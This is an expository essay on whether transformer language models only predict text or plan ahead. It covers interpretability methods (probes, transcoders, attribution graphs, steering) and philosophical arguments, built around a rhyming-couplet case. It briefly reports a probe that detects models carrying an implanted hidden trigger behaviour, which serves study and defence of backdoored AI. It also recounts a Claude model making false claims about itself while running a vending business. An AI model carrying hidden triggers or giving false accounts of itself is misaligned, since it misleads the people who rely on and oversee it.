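# Deflationary and goal-directed readings of transformer language models, and what mechanistic case studies add

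## How a language model produces text and how its inside is studied

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People disagree about how to describe what happens inside a model when it answers. Some hold that "it predicts text" is a complete description. Others hold that some of the behaviour comes from internal states that represent an outcome and select the steps towards it, which is close to what we mean by a person having a plan. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, has begun to provide evidence.

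A single line of verse illustrates the disagreement. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, a small commercial one that Anthropic released in October 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

On the deflationary reading, text prediction fully explains that line, so talk of plans, goals or beliefs adds nothing. At each step the model gave a high probability to a word that tends to follow words like the ones before it, and "rabbit" came last because it goes with carrots and rhymes with "grab it".

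On the goal-directed reading, a state inside the model already represented "rabbit" before the line began, and that state helped select the words leading up to "rabbit". The word "plan" then refers to a real cause of the line that an explanation based on likely next words leaves out.

Both readings fit the same seven words, so the couplet alone is not enough to decide between them. One also has to know what the network computed while producing those words, which requires some understanding of how it is built.

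### From text to the next token

Language models operate on tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which include words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The models studied in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also have a special "Caps Lock" token, so the acronym DAG is represented as that token followed by "dag". A line break is a token too, and the network performs computation at its position even though a human reader sees no new words there. Lindsey and colleagues several times found important information at the positions of line breaks and punctuation marks.

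One run of the network, a forward pass, turns the text so far into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Given "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (an example from Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

Almost all current language models have the same basic design, the transformer. It begins by assigning each token a long list of numbers, a vector, which is at first the same wherever that token appears. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, and each part reads the current vectors and adds something to them:

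h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors passing through the network, which researchers call the residual stream. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step, normalisation, that will matter below.) Each part only adds to these vectors, so at any depth they equal the starting vectors plus everything the earlier parts have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the main reason why transformers are suited to dissection, because researchers can split the result into contributions and ask where each came from.

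Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. A head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings over a mixture of information from them in proportion to the weights. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine where the information comes from, and other parts of the head separately determine what information is carried. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" to the position of "it".

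Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers apply the same operation at each position separately, without moving information between positions. An MLP takes the vector at one position, spreads it over many artificial neurons, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back. Much of the work of retrieving facts and combining simple pieces of information into more abstract ones seems to happen in these layers.

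After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software outside the network then picks a token. It can pick the most likely token every time, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the couplet, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text, and the procedure repeats. Each token takes one forward pass, so the rabbit line took at least seven.

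In each of the seven passes, attention can use the vectors from earlier positions, so a state computed at the line break can still influence the pass that produces the last word of the line. The design therefore allows a model to prepare early for a late word, but researchers have to examine a particular model to find out whether it does.

### Pretraining, post-training and the reward model

Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what attention and MLP layers do; nobody writes them by hand. In pretraining, developers run the network on text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions in the same style instead of an answer.

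Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good responses. People then compare and rank answers according to their preferences. Training involves far more answers than people can rank, so developers commonly fit a second network, the reward model, to the human rankings. The reward model scores new answers, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so if it gives high scores to some pointless habit, training will push the language model towards that habit.

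A chat is one long text with markers for whose turn it is, and the model continues the parts that belong to a character usually labelled the Assistant. Both before and after post-training, a forward pass takes in tokens and outputs probabilities for the next one. Post-training changes the weights, and hence the computation between input and output.

### Probes: is the information there?

A vector inside a language model contains thousands of unlabeled numbers. Going through the neurons one by one to see what each responds to mostly fails to explain what the numbers represent, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to spread each concept across many neurons.

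A probe gets around this by testing for one property at a time. Suppose a researcher collects a few thousand couplets, records the model's vector at the line break in each, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the last word of the second line from that vector. The simplest kind of probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts it to a prediction. If the probe predicts well on couplets it was not trained on, then the vector at the line break contains information about the coming rhyme.

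This inference can fail in two ways. First, a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise, so careful researchers also train a probe on the same vectors with random labels and report how much better the real probe does. Second, and more seriously, a vector can carry information that nothing later in the network uses, and no improvement to the classifier fixes this. Barez and colleagues accept "the property is encoded" as a conclusion from a probe but reject "the model uses the property". The imagined couplet experiment has a further problem. The first line ends in "grab it", and the sound alone narrows the possible endings to a handful, so a probe could score well by detecting the sound of that line even if the model had planned no word.

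Probes are still very good at detection. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with a deliberately implanted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. This is useful for warning that a trigger is present, but it doesn't explain how the trigger causes the behaviour.

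### Features: what is it about?

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Feature methods instead break the network's internal activity into many recurring pieces, and the researcher then works out what each piece responds to. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the network's activity that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. In practice, a feature is usually a direction, and it is active to the extent that the current vector points in that direction.

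Researchers name a feature by collecting the snippets of text on which it is most active, checking which output tokens it makes more likely, and writing a label such as "rabbit" or "capital cities". These labels are less precise than they appear in diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues report several errors in their easiest domain, two-digit addition, where they mistook a feature for the input pair "ends in 6, ends in 9" for a feature for sums ending in 5. Features can also be too narrow. The same group wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature active on all twelve, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. Researchers deal with this by grouping related features by hand, which works tolerably well but introduces their own judgement.

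### A stand-in for the MLP layers

A list of active features does not show which features led to which others. MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing this, since a feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder, which is trained to imitate the layer's output using a much larger set of units. Because only a few of these units are active at once, a person has some chance of interpreting them.

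Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training penalises the transcoder for failing to match the real MLPs' outputs and for having too many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

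Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which runs like the original but has interpretable parts. For a small research model with 18 layers, the largest replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they report a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The transcoder therefore misses a good deal of what the MLP layers do, and Barez and colleagues advise checking the match again for each model and task before relying on it.

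To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They measure the gap between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at every point and add it back as an error node. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run. On that prompt, this model's output exactly equals the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the equality holds only for the given input. The error nodes guarantee the match by supplying whatever was missing, so it cannot show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

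### Attribution graphs: what might have led to what?

With attention fixed and the MLP layers replaced, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence of A on B = activity of A × weight of the connection from A to B

The total input to any feature is then the sum of the influences on it. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these influences for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs, and each arrow's strength is the size of the influence.

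Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' simplified graph for this prompt, an arrow leads from a group of "Dallas" features to a group of "Texas" features, and another leads from "capital" to "say a capital". Both routes lead to "say Austin", and from there to the output. The graph also has direct arrows, such as one from "Texas" straight to the answer.

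The raw graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An algorithm discards the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. By default, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain, so people simplify the graph further by grouping and labelling nodes and choosing what to draw.

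Every such graph leaves some things out, most importantly why the attention heads drew on particular positions. The graph includes what the heads carried from one position to another, but the attention patterns themselves are taken as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which the model correctly answers with B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It leaves out the interesting part, how the model singled out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns.

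Error nodes are the other gap, because nothing leads into them and a trail that reaches one stops there. The same group tried a request for malicious software, written in scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the group could not trace where the refusal came from.

A cross-layer transcoder may also use fewer steps than the model does. On an analogy prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, an analysis with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. The result is much easier to read but possibly less accurate, so it may not show how many steps the model goes through internally.

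Lindsey and colleagues accordingly treat a graph as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Steering: does it happen in the real model?

Steering is the test. The researcher runs the original network, changes its internal activity partway through a forward pass, and watches what happens to the output. The simplest version adds a chosen direction v to the vector at some layer, with a strength α:

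h_changed = h + α × v

A negative α suppresses whatever the direction stands for. One can also delete information. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, after which the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A probe could have shown that the information was there. The deletion showed that the model had been relying on it. (Had nothing changed, that would have proved less, because networks often hold the same information in more than one place.)

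To test an attribution graph, researchers push a group of features below zero, or put in features from another prompt, and compare the effect with what they expected from the graph's arrows. For example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt with those of another state. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so the results could not influence those choices.

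These experiments keep attention patterns as they were in the undisturbed run, so they miss any effect that would have gone through a change in attention. Researchers usually change several features at once, and they try a range of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because the procedure forces features in the layers under intervention to behave as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure does not force.

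Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks on how far to trust the arrows. When they knocked out one feature and measured the effect on another, the sizes of the effects followed the graph's ranking fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. The local replacement model and the real one responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the differences grew over later layers. A short causal step in a graph therefore deserves more confidence than a long chain.

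A successful intervention can also be less specific than it seems. Pushing hard on one direction may disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route that the model does not normally take. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as a full account of the mechanism. Even without a full account, if suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changes how the next line ends, then the early state influenced the ending. That is strong evidence against the view that nothing in the model stood for the ending in advance.

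Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in one model and make no claim about how common the mechanisms are. The method also takes a lot of computing power. Barez and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,844 hours on a high-end H100 graphics processor to train a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model. Groups outside Anthropic have still adopted the method. Goodfire rebuilt it in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, and Neuronpedia, which hosts interactive versions of the graphs, describes joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

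A planned word that appears in a graph and survives a steering test is good evidence of planning. Because the success rate is low, a graph without one is only weak evidence against planning. The transcoder may have no feature for the word, or the plan may sit in the error nodes or the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that failing to find dangerous reasoning in a model should reassure people only slightly.

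## The arguments that a language model only predicts text

Many people think the way developers train and run language models already rules out plans and goals, so nobody needs to look inside a model to check. Shevlin (2026) collects some examples in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called a language model "just a statistical algorithm", and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of these systems, compared them to autocomplete. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, derisively calls this kind of dismissal "Justaism".

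"It just predicts the next token" can mean at least four things:

- Training objective: pretraining adjusts the weights to predict the next token, and for no other purpose.
- Output format: each forward pass ends in a set of probabilities for one token.
- Process: between input and output, the network only applies surface statistics, regularities about which words tend to appear near which.
- Mentality: the model has no beliefs, aims or understanding, and its words mean nothing to it.

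The claims about the objective and the output are close to plain fact. People dispute the claims about the process and about mentality, neither of which follows from the first two without extra premises. Most arguments for the deflationary reading are attempts to supply those premises.

### "It was only trained to predict"

The simplest argument is that training rewarded the network only for predicting the next token, and that a network trained for one thing does only that thing. If so, when the model is about to write "His", it computes what it needs for "His" and does nothing to prepare for a later word such as "rabbit".

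It helps to write the objective out. For a text of tokens x_1, x_2, and so on, and a network with weights θ, pretraining minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 adds 0, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The argument overlooks the sum. Write L_t for the term at position t and h_t for the vector that the network computes there at some layer. The vector h_t affects L_t, but later positions can also draw on it through attention, so it affects later terms too. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training should change things, therefore has two parts:

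∂L/∂h_t = ∂L_t/∂h_t + Σ_{j>t} ∂L_j/∂h_t

The first part makes the vector more useful for predicting the next token, and the second makes it more useful for predicting later ones. Training only on next-token prediction can therefore reward preparation for later tokens. Suppose a couplet in the training text ends in "rabbit", and the model would have predicted that word better if the vector at the line break had contained information about it. The error on "rabbit" then passes back through attention and adjusts the computation at the line break to include that information.

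How much a language model prepares for later tokens is an empirical question. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two reasons why an early vector might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. In breadcrumbs, the features that help with the next token happen to help with later ones as well. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models without the part of the gradient that runs from later predictions back to earlier positions, and measured how much worse these models did than ordinary ones.

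The first experiment used an artificial task in which it helps to prepare for later answers. The network reads a stream of random numbers x_n. The correct answer at each position is usually x_n itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer network can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up later. The ordinary networks learned to do this. Linear probes found sin(10x_n) in the vector at position n, where it did not help with the current answer. The probes could not have computed the sine from x, because x and sin(10x) are almost uncorrelated. With p at 0.3, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic network had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

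The effect was much smaller in real language. Wu and colleagues trained models of 124 million weights with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40, while a version that could not use earlier tokens at all reached only 5.33. The myopic version therefore kept nearly all the benefit of context without pre-caching. In a second set of models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, myopic training hurt performance more as size increased, and Wu and colleagues describe pre-caching as non-negligible in the larger ones. All of these models are small by current standards.

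Information can also turn up early for a third reason. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it is useful in one place will also appear in places where it is useless. They call this circuit sharing. It makes the case studies harder to interpret, since a "rabbit" state at a line break might be there only because the same computation is useful somewhere else.

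Rofin and colleagues also found a task that myopic networks could not learn. The network must find which token most often followed "A" in a random sequence. This requires marking each token right after an "A" while the sequence is still random, when the marks don't help to predict anything. Myopic networks get no training signal from later positions, so they never developed this two-step mechanism.

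### What pretraining does not reward

A better deflationist argument is that pretraining never rewards a model for choosing "starving" because it sets up "rabbit". During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the training text rather than from its own output, a method called teacher forcing. Errors in predicting later tokens can still change how the model computes the vectors at earlier positions, but they can't correct its choice of earlier tokens, because it didn't choose them.

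*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a puzzle to show how badly next-token prediction can fail. Several paths lead out from a start point, and one of them ends at a goal. The network receives the start, the goal and a list of all the links, and must write out the path from start to goal. An easy solution is to begin at the goal, follow the links back to the start, and reverse the result.

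Teacher forcing lets the network solve most of the puzzle without looking ahead. When the network has to predict the fourth point on the path, its input already includes the correct third point, so it can look up the one link that leads onwards from there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The cheat works at every step except the first, where several links lead away from the start and the network must look ahead to find the right one. Once the network has learned the cheat, it loses most of the training signal that could have taught it to look ahead. The transformers and the Mamba networks, which have a different design, both failed completely on new puzzles of the kind they had trained on.

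*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same puzzle, reports that more training data does not help. Bachmann and Nagarajan sometimes succeeded by hiding the correct path and training the network to predict all of it at once. The weakness compounds when the network generates text by itself. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), the model gets the crucial early token wrong and then has to continue from its own mistake, which it never had to do in training.

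These results show that next-token training can fail to teach planning even when planning is easy, but not that it must always fail. The poets whose couplets are in the training data picked their early words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that represents the coming rhyme has a better chance of predicting those words. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues more generally that people had motives when they wrote the training text, and that a model that captures those motives will predict the text better.

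Reinforcement learning changes the situation more directly. Here the model writes a whole answer y itself and receives a score R(y). In the simplest version, training then moves the weights in the direction

R(y) × Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Every token in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, including an early token whose only merit was that it made a good ending possible. Most current assistants have gone through some training of this kind, so Hussain and colleagues are right that "only trained to predict the next token" is now often false. They add that pretraining still takes up the vast majority of the data and computing power.

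The other premise, that a network trained for one thing does only that thing, is even weaker. Hussain and colleagues respond by joking that if simple objectives produced only simple systems, evolution would have made humans "just next-child producers". They admit that the comparison is loose, since our ancestors' environment may have provided richer training than internet text.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, uses the same analogy and adds a concrete case from interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line break will fall in text of fixed width, which is about as pure a next-token task as one could find. Claude turned out to keep track of its position in the line with curves that wind through a six-dimensional space, and to compare quantities by rotating those curves. Nobody could have read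 this off the objective. Training selects for good predictions and leaves open how the network makes them, so the argument from the objective cannot tell us whether the network plans. (The evolution analogy cannot tell us either. It shows that complex machinery may develop under a simple objective, which is a long way from showing that it did.)

### One token at a time, in a fixed number of steps

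Some people find the output format more telling than the objective. A system that only ever commits to one token, they think, cannot have the whole sentence in view. But a basic rule of probability allows us to write the probability of any text as a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

The rule holds whatever process produced the text. Even a careful novelist's output can be described in this form, so the form doesn't rule out any process.

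A sceptic can reply that real models make mistakes, and mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token text has a more than 86% chance of containing at least one error. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a well-known version of this argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan answer that the argument is about carrying out a plan. A model might represent a good plan and still make errors while writing it down, and a procedure that checks the text and backs up after an error could still carry out the plan.

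Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, has pressed a stronger objection, based on computing time. It goes roughly like this:

1. Planning involves search, and hard problems need far more of it than easy ones.
2. A language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem.
3. So the model cannot be planning, and its plausible plans must come from something closer to retrieval.

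The second premise is nearly right for a single forward pass. Attention covers more positions as the text grows, but the number of layers stays fixed. This also fixes the number of sequential computing steps, so a single pass cannot carry out a search of unlimited length.

A model that fails on problems requiring exhaustive search can still plan in a limited way. To complete a couplet, it needs a few words that rhyme with "grab it", a way to choose one, and six words that lead up to it. A rough heuristic is often enough for this. People also plan mostly by heuristics and fail on problems that require exhaustive search, but we don't usually conclude that they never plan.

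Computation can also add up across tokens. The network that summed ten sines made up for having few layers by doing a little of the work at each position. Wu and colleagues found signs of the same thing in multiplication, where pre-caching seemed to explain how a model can use the extra passes it gets from meaningless filler tokens. A model that writes out a thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers runs a thousand more passes, and each pass can read everything written so far. A model can write more for a harder problem, and so use more computation on it.

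Written-out reasoning does not help the case for *internal* planning, however, because a written plan tells us little about what happens within and between passes when the model writes none. Kambhampati's argument therefore still applies to unwritten planning, which must fit into a fixed number of layers at each position, so we should expect it to be short and rough.

### Brittle performance

Other arguments begin with what models get wrong. Imagine a tutor whose student does well on arithmetic tests. The tutor then learns that the student scores no better than chance on tests set by other teachers, and starts to suspect memorised answers. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the equivalent argument about language models the robustness strategy:

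1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on one such task.
3. So we should lower our confidence that the model has the capacity, because the capacity no longer gives the best explanation of the successes.

One much-discussed failure involves an old riddle in which a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In 2024, people noticed that models still gave this answer in versions where the *mother* had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. It looks as if the models matched the text to the original riddle and repeated its solution.

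The standard reply distinguishes competence from performance. Someone who knows how to add will still make mistakes when tired or distracted, and models have their own sources of interference. They used to be notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception. They also point out that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the Ark.

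A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks a capacity only if a model with the capacity would be much less likely to fail that way. The strawberry error is likely either way because of the tokens, so we learn almost nothing from it about whether the model can count. The riddle is better evidence, because someone who takes in that the mother is dead will rarely answer "the mother", whereas a system that recites the familiar solution will do so repeatedly. Grzankowski and colleagues liken this to the Moses question but concede that people may be less vulnerable to the riddle, which substantially weakens the comparison. The failure is decent evidence that the models were reciting on that riddle, but weaker evidence about other problems, because a system may recite answers to some problems and work out others.

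Better tests are hard to design. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which test questions it contains. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not make it new enough, and nobody has a good account of how new it must be.

Defenders of competence also have a problem, because if they can attribute every failure to performance, no failure can count against their view. They would do better to say in advance what the competence consists of inside the network, so that others can look for it.

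### From form to meaning

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument about meaning, using a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and, after listening for long enough, becomes good at predicting one islander's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never had any way to connect the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

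The argument behind the story has three premises. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to convey. Text contains only the words, or form. One cannot learn a relation from only one side of it. If these premises are true, a model trained only on text does not learn what the text means.

A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that stitch words together according to how words usually combine. As Grzankowski and colleagues report their view, a model produces text without intending to communicate anything and without representing the world or what its reader is thinking.

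Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt Bender and Koller from their complaint about Justaism. That seems fair, because Bender and Koller use the octopus argument to explain which capacity they think models lack and why.

The argument's weak premise is that text contains only one side of the relation. What people write depends on the world, so text carries traces of it, and a good enough predictor might reconstruct some of what lies behind the text. The clearest demonstration uses the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves and found that they could decode the state of the board from its internal activity. Later studies found this board representation fragile, especially for distinguishing positions that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues suggest this happens because the next token gives no clear training signal about squares that don't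 affect which moves are currently legal. The representation of those squares then depends on the weaker effects of later moves and circuit sharing.

So training on form alone can produce a partial model of what generated the form, though the model tends to be patchy where immediate prediction doesn't require it. This is evidence against the claim that language models have no model of the world, although it comes from a game with 64 squares, which is far simpler than the real world. Present-day assistants also learn from more than text, since many process images and post-training adjusts them to human preferences. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that models learn to represent people's intentions in the process, but they report no experiment that shows this.

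Bender and Koller's octopus argument rules out planning only if having a plan requires understanding in their sense, which depends on what we take a plan to be. Rhyme is a property of form, so an octopus that had learned which words sound alike could settle on "rabbit" and choose the preceding words to fit, without knowing what a rabbit is. One can therefore accept their argument and still expect a network to contain a state that fixes the end of a line in advance.

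### Causal history and levels of description

Grzankowski and colleagues use the name "etiological strategy" for a further set of arguments, in which the way a model's behaviour came about is the reason not to explain it in mental terms. According to some of these arguments, the mental explanation is *superfluous* because the model learned to predict text, which accounts for its apparent assertions without any mention of beliefs. According to others, the mental explanation is *excluded*. One example is the stochastic-parrots argument, on which real understanding requires a history of sharing thoughts with others, which no language model has.

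An argument from superfluity works only if accepting the deflationary explanation means giving up the mental one, and the deflationary explanation is the better of the two.

It is hard to show that two descriptions of a system compete, because descriptions at different levels can both be true. Shevlin draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. For instance, to sense temperature, a person has to detect when it is too hot or too cold. One procedure for this compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells. Nerves running to the brain carry out the comparison, but describing the nerves does not make the description of the comparison redundant.

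In the case of the couplet, "it predicts the next token" describes what the model computes. "It settled on 'rabbit' early and chose words to fit" and "it improvised and found a rhyme when it got to the end" would describe two competing procedures for computing it. Either procedure would be a way of predicting the next token, so people who answer "it's planning" with "no, it's predicting the next token" are rejecting a claim about how the model computes something by stating what it computes.

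The remaining requirement is that the deflationary explanation be better. Its main attraction is simplicity, because it doesn't invoke beliefs or aims. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is also uninformative. "It learned to predict text" fits equally well whether the model solves or fails a puzzle about someone's false belief. If we suppose instead that the model can keep track of what other people believe, we expect it to solve related puzzles, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong.

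A deflationist could say that the real rival explanation is shallow pattern matching, in which case small changes to the puzzle should ruin the model's performance. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how the model produces its answer, but it doesn't follow from the training objective.

The superfluity argument succeeds in one important area, models' reports about themselves. Human writing is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings, so a model trained on it will produce similar descriptions whether or not it has anything to describe. Shevlin separates this point from the mistake about levels. Here the two explanations compete, because both are about what caused the words.

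Models also generate false statements about themselves. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending business in its offices, the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model's statement that it planned its rhyme is therefore very weak evidence that it did, which is one reason to examine its internal activity instead.

Exclusion arguments have a different problem, because they need a premise about what some mental state requires, and cognitive science has rarely settled such questions. For example, the claim that models cannot feel pain because they have no bodies assumes that pain requires a body, which is disputed. The crudest exclusion argument is "it's just a machine", the other kind of Justaism that Hussain and colleagues criticise. If cognition is defined as exclusively human, this argument is valid, but only because of the definition.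 Hussain and colleagues note that biologists made progress with animal minds after they stopped defining emotion and self-awareness as exclusively human.

Shevlin accepts part of these arguments. Some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they depend on how a system works inside. For example, people who report having no mental imagery can still solve puzzles about rotating objects, and we say that they manage without imagery rather than that they have a special kind of it. Nausea and pain are probably deep too, and he thinks language models are unlikely to have them. Belief and desire are "shallow" by comparison. We ascribe them mostly from stable patterns in what someone does, so an unfamiliar mechanism is less of an obstacle to ascribing them.

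Shevlin distinguishes three general positions. Language models may be mindless machines, to which mental terms do not apply. They may be mere role-players, which we can usefully describe in mental terms as we do fictional characters. Or they may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires in a thin sense and perhaps little else. He leans towards the third, partly because we can often predict what an assistant will do by assuming that it has aims and beliefs, and there should be some explanation for why that works.

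Grzankowski, Shevlin and colleagues defend a similar view, which they call modest inflationism. They also give some weight to how many people describe models in mental terms. This is weak support because, as both papers acknowledge, people did the same with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

### Which claims a look inside can test

The claims about the objective and the output format can be settled without experiments. The claim about the output format is true, and the claim about the objective is true of base models but false of most assistants. We can't infer from either how the network arrives at its probabilities.

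Internal evidence can help test only some parts of the claim about mentality. No attribution graph will show whether a model feels anything, and Bender and Koller's argument depends as much on what meaning is as on any fact about a network. Thin versions of belief and aim are easier to test, because they concern which internal states lead to which behaviour.

Interpretability is most useful for testing the claim about the process, provided the claim's defenders say what they mean by "statistics". If "surface statistics" covers anything a network learned from text, it also covers a planning procedure learned from text, and no experiment could count against the claim.

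A narrower version of the argument can be tested. It holds that the model picks each word by what tends to follow the words before it, and that the rhyme matters only when the last word is due. If so, no state at the line break should represent "rabbit" specifically, rather than the sound of "grab it", and suppressing any state found there should leave "His hunger was like a starving" mostly unchanged. The narrow version is false for this couplet if a state for "rabbit" is already active at the line break and replacing it with a state for another word changes both the last word and the words leading up to it.

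## What counts as a plan or a goal, and what evidence would show one

Two people could agree that an experiment shows a state for "rabbit" shaping the whole second line of the couplet, but disagree about whether Claude 3.5 Haiku had the goal of writing "rabbit", because they mean different things by "goal". Three meanings are common, and some require much more than others.

### Three standards for having a goal

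The interpretive standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When we take what he called the intentional stance towards a system, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as being that we are justified in ascribing such states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, by supposing that a chess program wants to win, we can predict that it will move a threatened queen without having seen its code. By this standard, we can ascribe that goal to the program even if nothing inside it looks like a goal.

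Grzankowski and colleagues support this approach with an argument from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had exchanged letters with a pen pal all your life, you would be sure your pen pal had a mind, even if you had never met. Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to abandon that belief just because the pen pal turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues take the argument to establish only a default, which further evidence can overturn.

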